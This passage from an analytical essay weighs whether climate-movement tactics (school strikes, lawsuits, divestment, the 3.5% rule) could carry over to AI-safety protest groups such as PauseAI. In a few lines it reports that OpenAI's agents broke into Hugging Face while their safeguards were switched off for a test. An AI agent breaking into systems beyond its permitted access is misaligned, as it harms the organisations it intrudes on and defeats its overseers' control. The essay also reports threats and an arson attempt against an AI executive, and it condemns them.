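| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco | About 24 | A freeze, and data centres' use of water |
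| 20 October 2026 | SUNY Purchase | Dozens | A freeze, jobs, learning |
| 27 October 2026 | Albuquerque | More than 100 | Data centres |
| From 23 November 2026 | San Francisco | One or two fasting | Extinction |

Among marches, those about extinction have drawn bigger single crowds than those about jobs or water. But San Francisco has many people who work on AI, and its march was on a weekend in March, whereas Albuquerque's was on a Tuesday in a much smaller city. When the October walkout came to San Francisco, also on a Tuesday, it drew about an eighth as many people as the March event. The day of the week and the organisers' effort may explain more of the differences in the table than the subject does.

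The answer is the opposite if other kinds of protest are counted, as the crowded planning meetings and the November ballot measures on data centres show. In 2023 some 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months, partly over AI, and won a contract that limits how studios may use AI. The writers were adults with a union, and studios could not get new scripts without them, whereas students who walk out of lectures put no such pressure on OpenAI.

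Worries about work, bills and water have therefore brought out far more people than worries about extinction, though seldom outside AI companies' offices. Combining the two sets of worries isn't easy. As Transformer points out, climate activists disagree about a great deal but all want to slow global warming, while Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who worry about superintelligence have no such shared aim. A freeze comes closest, because it would help all three groups, at least for a time.

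### The school strikes at the same stage

On 15 March 2019, seven months after Greta Thunberg's first protest, school strikes drew an average of about 2,100 people each, counting only those for which organisers reported a figure. The October walkout had roughly 50 sites, and those with a published figure drew dozens of people each. If the average across all sites was 50, the walkout drew 2,500 people, a thousandth of the March 2019 turnout. Even an average of 200 would bring the total to only 10,000.

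The comparison is partly unfair to Irreplaceable, which was two months old. A comparison with the first seven months of the school strikes will be possible in March 2027. PauseAI has existed since 2023, so the same allowance doesn't apply to it. A small start also proves little by itself. Zero Hour's climate march in Washington was about the size of the London march against AI, and the mass strikes began eight months later. But people remember Zero Hour because of what followed, and most movements that gather a few hundred people never grow much beyond that.

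The school strikes had an advantage that campus walkouts lack. A 15-year-old who skips school breaks a rule, and teachers, parents and ministers have to react. Few people notice when a university student misses a lecture, so a campus walkout is in practice an ordinary rally. School pupils took part in New Mexico, but most of the October sites seem to have relied on universities.

### Threats and violence

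Peaceful groups have also had to answer for alleged threats of violence. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that a man who had co-founded Stop AI with Reichstadter in 2024 had threatened to go to several of them and "murder people". Both founders had earlier been involved in PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Fortune (2026) that she had "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. Stop AI said it had expelled the man, warned the police about him and rejected what he had done.

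In April 2026, someone tried to set fire to Sam Altman's home in San Francisco with a petrol bomb, and prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man. PauseAI condemned the attack. Reporters still questioned both PauseAI and Stop AI, partly because the accused had taken part in PauseAI's public online chat. A group cannot screen the people who join an open chat, and one that warns of human extinction will attract some who conclude that anything is justified.

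Nobody has measured how much these events harmed the peaceful groups. The radical flank effect is unlikely to help them, because it depends on the public seeing the radical and moderate groups as separate. In this case, the man accused of making threats had once belonged to the moderate group, and the public had barely heard of either. Many Fortune readers probably first heard of PauseAI in an article about an attack on Altman.

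Activists also need employees to feel safe enough to talk to them outside an office, and a company that has locked its doors once has good reason to keep protesters at a distance. This may be one reason PauseAI now treats even harsh language as a risk, as its break with PauseAI US showed.

### Why no change can be credited to the protests yet

In September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies said some of what the marchers had wanted to hear. Amodei wrote on 12 September that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman warned two days later that humanity could lose control of the future to AI. The walkout took place more than five weeks after Altman's warning, and Irreplaceable used both quotes to recruit people for it, so the executives influenced the walkout rather than the reverse.

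The earlier marches could have played some part. In March, the San Francisco marchers had asked for companies to slow down together, which is close to what Amodei proposed in September. But several events in between were more immediate causes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and two days later Leo Gao, a researcher still at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone. A chief executive has more reason to listen to researchers who might leave than to 200 marchers.

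Protest might have influenced those researchers in turn. Former employees marched in San Francisco, and people at the companies had walked past a man during his 30-day hunger strike. To test this, someone could interview staff who resigned or spoke out, and ask when they changed their minds and what they had been reading or seeing at the time.

The methods that worked for the school strikes can't settle the question either. The walkout came two weeks before an election, which suits the rainfall method, but it was far too small for any effect on votes to be detectable. The strikes of September 2019 drew about 1.7% of Germany's population, whereas even 10,000 people would be only 0.003% of Americans. To learn something on a smaller scale, organisers could compare local news coverage and new sign-ups on campuses where it rained on 20 October with those on campuses that stayed dry, or record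 how many of the people who walked out came to another meeting before Christmas.

Irreplaceable's organisers cite a precedent from 1982, when about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. On the walkout page, they write that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The two governments signed a treaty to scrap their medium-range missiles in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. The rally may have helped to make arms control popular in the United States, but the five-year gap and the change of Soviet leader make its effect on the treaty hard to judge.

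The only effect of the AI protests that can be traced from person to person is more protest. Reichstadter's fast in 2025 inspired Trazzi's, according to TechSpot. Trazzi then helped organise the San Francisco march the following March, and Reichstadter took part in it. The campaign behind that march, Stop the AI Race, was a partner in the October walkout, and one of its organisers spoke outside OpenAI that day. A lone protest also inspired others in the climate movement, but there the number of people multiplied within months, while the AI protests have so far mostly spread from one committed activist to another.

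## Whether the lessons carry over: the arguments for and against

AI protests may be small because they are new, or because AI campaigners lack something that the climate movement had. The case for borrowing a climate tactic has three premises:

1. The tactic produced an outcome for the climate movement.
2. It did so through a particular mechanism.
3. The conditions that this mechanism needs also hold for AI.

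If all three are true, the tactic will probably work for AI too, unless something peculiar to AI gets in the way.

Activists often copy a tactic without checking that it worked. In the mid-1980s, American students built replicas of South African shantytowns on campus to press their colleges to sell shares in companies that did business with the apartheid state. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) describes the sociologist Sarah Soule's study of the tactic. Students elsewhere quickly copied the shantytowns because they were striking and drew reporters, yet colleges with shantytowns divested more slowly than colleges without them. Students may have built them where the trustees were most stubborn, so the finding doesn't prove that they backfired.

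### Do the conditions hold?

| Tactic | What it needs | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| School strikes | Adults who listen to the strikers and can vote for a party that owns the issue | Parents at home, and the German Greens | Many students live away, and there is no such party |
| Lawsuits | An injury today and a law with a definite duty | Fires and droughts, and laws with emissions targets | Harm from chatbots but not yet from loss of control, and few definite duties |
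| Electoral pressure | Candidates who need these voters, in a party that can win | Democrats in 2020 | Few people vote on AI, and both parties are divided |
| Divestment | People whom the company depends on and who care about its reputation | Governments and banks, to a small extent | The companies' own staff |

The best-measured effect of the school strikes is the German Greens' gain of about half a point, which seems to have come through the strikers' parents. An American parent whose child comes home frightened of AI has no equivalent party to vote for. Primaries are a partial substitute, but the leading candidates in this year's most expensive AI primary broadly agreed on the issue. In about half of US states, citizens can put a law on the ballot, so a worried parent there could vote for a policy without needing a party. Countries with proportional voting, such as Germany and the Netherlands,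 are closer to the conditions the school strikers had in 2019. But their governments have less power over companies based in California than the US government does, although the European Union can set rules for models sold in its member states.

Plaintiffs who sue over catastrophic AI risk still cannot show a present injury, so suits over harm already done, or over a missed deadline in an AI law, are more likely to succeed.

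Sunrise gained influence because Joe Biden needed young left-wing voters to win in 2020. Few voters today choose a candidate based on AI policy, so candidates risk less by ignoring it. Campaigners have tried to build support by linking AI to other worries. In April 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a coalition letter urging politicians to disavow Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC. The letter listed rising costs, harms to children, lost jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power in a few companies. Student AI safety groups also worry about concentration of power, but the list does not include loss of control over AI.

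Divestment has only just become possible for the companies that matter most. Anthropic went public in November 2026. OpenAI had said by September that it was holding off for the year, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The formula for oil shares gives a similar answer here. Suppose that companies which build frontier AI or supply its chips and computing make up 30% of the stock market, and that their shares move closely with the rest of it (ρ = 0.9). If a tenth of all investors' money divests and the yearly premium for holding shares is 6%, the companies' cost of capital rises by

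6% × 0.30 × 0.11 × 0.19 ≈ 0.04 percentage points.

That is twice the figure for oil, but far too small to stop a training run. Divesting would also be harder for a university, because giving up 30% of the market is a much bigger bet than giving up 5%. Any effect would have to come through stigma, most likely among the companies' employees, whose revolt over Leading the Future seems to have influenced OpenAI's president.

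### A few companies and little time

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a veteran of climate work, points out that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading companies and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter. This favours AI campaigners, who can march to most of the relevant head offices in an afternoon and would need far fewer countries to sign a treaty. The advantage may not last. The essay cites researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, who argue that prevention gets harder as more developers become able to build advanced systems, so societies should also prepare to absorb the shocks.

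Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) adds two more reasons AI risk is easier to address than climate change. Cutting emissions means spending trillions of dollars to rebuild power, transport and heating, whereas AI safety measures would cost very little by comparison. Red tape now mostly delays wind farms and power lines, which hurts the climate, while anything that slows AI gives safety researchers more time. Both points hold for the cost of the safety work itself, but a halt would also cost companies and investors expected profits, which they would fight to keep.

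Other differences favour climate campaigners. In 1975 solar panels cost roughly 400 times what they did in 2023, and as the price fell, power companies with no interest in the climate began to buy them. Second Thoughts argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to beat unsafe AI on price in the same way. Customers want systems that follow instructions, so companies have some reason to fix obvious faults, but much less reason to fix dangers that appear only in systems more capable than today's. AI campaigners will therefore depend on rules for longer. They will also struggle to show volunteers progress, because another year without a catastrophe is all they can point to, whereas a climate group can point to a new wind farm.

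The shortage of time counts against some tactics much more than others. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The climate campaigns took these lengths of time:

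| Campaign | Time from first action to result |
|---|---|
| School strikes to Germany's climate package | 13 months |
| Sunrise's sit-in to the Inflation Reduction Act | 3 years 9 months |
| *Held v. Montana*, filing to final ruling | 4 years 9 months |
| Pacific students to the world court's opinion | 6 years |
| Harvard divestment | Nearly a decade |

The movement did not cause all of these results, but their order is informative. If the most dangerous systems are two or three years away, as many AI safety campaigners fear, a divestment campaign or constitutional lawsuit that starts now will probably finish too late. Second Thoughts recommended a long-term strategy, partly because it expected the serious risks to be further off. That looked more reasonable in 2023 than it does now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, in July 2026. The paper's advice to build organisations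 before knowing which law to ask for is still sound, because many of the well-designed parts of the Inflation Reduction Act came from groups that had spent years on climate policy.

Da Rui and Fournes make a similar argument for PauseAI. They expect a sudden event to open a short period in which governments will consider a pause, and think that only a movement that already exists could use it. Climate history gives them some support, since neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to changes on anything like the scale of the damage. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites the philosopher Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas at the same time. The Hugging Face break-in was a crisis, and there were plenty of proposals, but there was no large movement. People pointed out that OpenAI had switched off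 the model's safeguards for a test, and then news coverage turned to other subjects.

### Disputed forecasts and useful products

Climate campaigners could say that 97% of climate scientists agreed with them, but AI campaigners have no figure as strong. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites 86% of AI researchers as believing that the problem of controlling AI is real and important, but a researcher can believe that and still think a catastrophe very unlikely or a pause unwise. This hurts lawsuits and treaties most, because a judge or minister who would rather wait can always find a respected expert who agrees.

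It matters less for protest. Scientists had agreed about global warming for years before 2018, and emissions kept rising. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists faith in facts and attachment to a single number among the climate movement's mistakes. Many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. After 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. An AI group that names a year for the arrival of superintelligence could face the same problem the year after.

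AI companies also sell something that students like. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, by a researcher at Social Change Lab, lists what a movement needs: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story, resources and political openings. It found the grievances weak because people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. Opinion has since shifted a long way, and polls now show that most young Americans are mainly concerned about AI, but they still use chatbots. Their continued use is an obstacle to boycotts and to campaigns against university contracts.

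A freeze on AI development would ask far less of ordinary people than phasing out gas boilers does, since students could keep the chatbots they have. The people with most to lose from a freeze are those whom a future system might help, such as patients with diseases that nobody can yet treat. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and AI campaigners need an answer for those patients. The obvious answer is that a delay postpones a cure, whereas losing control of AI could prevent one for good, but that persuades only people who already take the risk seriously.

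### Rivalry with China

A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. A country that slows its AI companies faces the same problem, and the more serious one that a rival may gain a military and economic lead. ABC News lists the White House's wish to stay ahead of China among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with profit and competition between the companies. When company leaders called for a slowdown in September, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

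The rivalry counts strongly against demands that one country stop alone. Student groups can avoid this objection by asking each company or government to stop if the others do, as the San Francisco marchers did. Whether China would agree is uncertain. Da Rui and Fournes note that its 2025 AI safety framework added loss of control to the risks it tracks, but that Beijing was also reportedly planning $295 billion of data centres. Climate campaigners once gave up on China after it helped to sink the 2009 Copenhagen summit, and it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. But the parallel with AI is weaker than it looks, because China makes the panels for profit and a pause would offer no such reward.

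A student movement can't easily pressure both sides, either. The school strikes spread through much of the world but barely reached China, where police in Guilin told Howey Ou, the country's best-known striker, that she needed a permit. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia.

### An issue without a party

Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no issue other than AI has put the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the same side as Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders. In climate politics, many Republican voters dropped their support for the Green New Deal once it became well known, and a Republican Congress later cut much of the Inflation Reduction Act. An AI law with support from both parties would be more likely to survive an election. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy,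 told Transformer that the movement must avoid "at all costs" the polarisation seen in climate politics.

The strikes shifted votes in Germany because voters already associated one party with the issue, and Sunrise won a say in Biden's climate policy by working inside one party. Campaigners who stay neutral give up working through a party, the mechanism with the best evidence behind it, though their gains may last longer. Neutrality is probably the better choice if they want a treaty that several presidents must keep, but not if they need a law within two years. Student groups may struggle to stay neutral anyway, since most of the October walkout's partners were progressive organisations and the members of Congress who signed the pledge against Leading the Future were Democrats.

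### When company leaders ask for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, a much smaller request than asking it to slow development now.

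Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in a 3,800-word essay that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed on social media, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) in The New York Times. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

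The essay contains commitments that outsiders can check. Amodei promised to give independent evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also set out agreements for governments, in order of difficulty: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then tests of models before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

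No oil company did anything similar while the climate movement was growing. De Simone recalls that companies such as Exxon lied about what fossil fuels do, and climate campaigners spent years establishing that there was a problem. AI campaigners can skip that stage and quote the chief executives, as Irreplaceable did. They can also hold the companies to a published promise, which is easier than persuading them to make one. A student group could ask every few months how many outside evaluators have badges at each company and what they have been allowed to see.

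The calls also make it harder to recruit. A movement needs an opponent, and when that opponent agrees with it, the problem can seem solved. Matthews describes how democratic governments weaken movements by adopting some of their demands or giving their leaders official positions, and companies can do the same. The advocacy group Public Citizen, responding to an earlier appeal from the industry, said it was hard to take Silicon Valley seriously when "they invented the problem in the first place". After the September calls, the advocacy group Fight for the Future published *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), and the title is good advice. The executives may be sincere and still benefit from rules they help to write. Their agreement also depends on everyone else slowing down, so it will change little until somebody enforces it. On balance, their calls help campaigners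 who want binding rules but hurt those who rely on anger at the companies.

### A broad movement or a narrow one

Supporters of a broad movement want to combine the fear of losing control of AI with worries about jobs, children and data centres. Polls support this approach. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a marketing group that works on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. In a survey by Anthropic, 64% chose job loss and 27% chose AI that escapes human control. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that people worried about extinction need allies because the AI industry will always have more money than they do. He says that Congress will pass some kind of AI legislation and that whoever has organised will shape it.

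Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, fears that a popular AI safety movement would become an "omnicause" and drop existential risk while trying to get a law passed. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the issue would overwhelm an alliance with other critics of AI, and gave data centres' water use as an example. Leicht also thinks a badly run popular campaign could damage what he considers the field's best assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. A case from 2025 gives this some support. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public outreach and parted with him little more than two weeks later, when clips spread of him saying that people should burn down the AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

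Leicht's fear fits what happened to Biden's spending plans, which lost child care and family leave but kept most of the climate money. Negotiators drop whatever has the weakest support, and in an AI package today that would be the limits on the most powerful models. McCoy's side can reply that without a coalition those limits wouldn't be in the package at all. Both arguments are right, and together they suggest that a coalition helps only if the safety groups inside it have enough members to insist on the limits.

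Relying on insiders carries risks too. Safety advocates helped shape Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act. Trump cancelled the order, and the EU set out to weaken and delay parts of the act. Experts could win those rules without a popular movement, but they had nobody to defend the rules afterwards. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab also thinks that insiders underestimate how well the public can follow complicated subjects.

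PauseAI makes one narrow demand and lets people support it for any reason. Its local groups may act independently but must follow a common charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI lists ways it could fail, including becoming known for hating technology, being associated with violence and gradually drifting towards other causes, and gives an early warning sign for each. This is the most careful plan any of the groups has published, but it will work only if volunteers who joined because they were worried about jobs keep working for a treaty on superintelligence.

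Groups could also choose a shared worry that is closer to loss of control than water bills are. Unpublished research by Social Change Lab, described in Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. A campaign against machines that choose whom to kill leads naturally to the question of who can stop them, and a company can't resolve that concern by moving a data center to another county.

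### Is climate too slow to be a model?

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can object that climate action has been too slow to serve as a model. Scientists began to recognise climate change as a problem in the 1950s, governments signed the Paris Agreement in 2015, and the world still passed 1.5°C. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British group, prefers the campaign against the slave trade as a model, but that campaign took 20 years to win its first major law, and abolition took about three decades more.

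The climate movement's progress has been slow partly because governments had to replace machinery across whole economies, and clean technology was expensive for most of the movement's history. Neither problem would delay a limit on a few companies' training runs, so the climate record probably understates how fast a similar movement could change AI policy. But unlike climate campaigners, AI campaigners may have to succeed by a deadline nobody knows.

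Second Thoughts suggests nuclear proliferation as a closer comparison, because there too a few actors control a dangerous technology and safety brings no profit. Europe's campaign against genetically modified crops is another. It faced a small number of companies, gained from public alarm over mad cow disease, and was followed by a halt in EU approvals of new crops from 1998 to 2004. In both cases governments restricted a technology before it had spread everywhere, a chance climate policy never had. But governments already feared nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and European shoppers gave up very little by refusing modified maize. AI campaigners would need to check, for these cases too, whether each premise holds for AI.

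### Do you only need 3.5 percent?

Activists in many movements believe that a campaign wins once 3.5% of the population takes part. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group, called the figure close to dogma among groups from Extinction Rebellion to Sunrise. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 with Maria Stephan. Every campaign in the data that mobilised at least 3.5% of the population succeeded.

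All the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as successful if it reached its goal within a year or two and visibly affected the result. They chose such goals partly because it is easy to tell whether a campaign has reached them. Matthews, who belonged to Extinction Rebellion, found no nonviolent campaigns in the data from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand, and none that asked a parliament for an environmental law.

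Mass protest also works differently against a dictator than against an elected government. According to the Commons Library, a huge crowd threatens a regime because it disrupts the economy, shows how widely people sympathise, and persuades officials and soldiers to change sides. A dictator may fall within days if soldiers refuse to shoot, but an elected government facing a large climate march doesn't need soldiers to stay in power. It can wait for the next election, promise a review or adopt the easiest demand.

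The 3.5% figure has problems even for revolutions. It counts only the people visible at a movement's largest single event, and the movement behind them was usually much broader. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the figure a description of past movements, not a recipe. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 drew more than 6% of the population and failed, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. None of the organisers in the data were aiming for that figure. A group that reaches it by advertising one big day, without the years of organising that used to precede such a crowd, may not have the power those movements had.

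New Zealand offers a rare test of the 3.5% threshold in a democracy. On 27 September 2019 about 170,000 people, or 3.5% of the population, joined its climate strike, and Greenpeace told its followers that this was enough to change the world. According to Te Papa, the national museum, strikers in March had asked for a Zero Carbon Act, an end to all exploration and extraction of fossil fuels, and limits on farm emissions. Fossil fuel extraction continued after the September strike. Parliament passed the act that November, but the government had introduced the bill in May, before the strike.

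A new coalition took office in New Zealand in 2023, and RNZ (2025) found that it had repealed, defunded or delayed dozens of climate measures, including a plan to charge for farm emissions and a 2018 ban on new oil and gas exploration. It also weakened the country's methane target, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights*. The school strikers now want the exploration ban back, according to School Strike 4 Climate's *School Strike For Climate To Hold Strike*. In the United States, 3.5% of the population would be about 12 million people, more than a thousand times a generous estimate of turnout at the October walkout.
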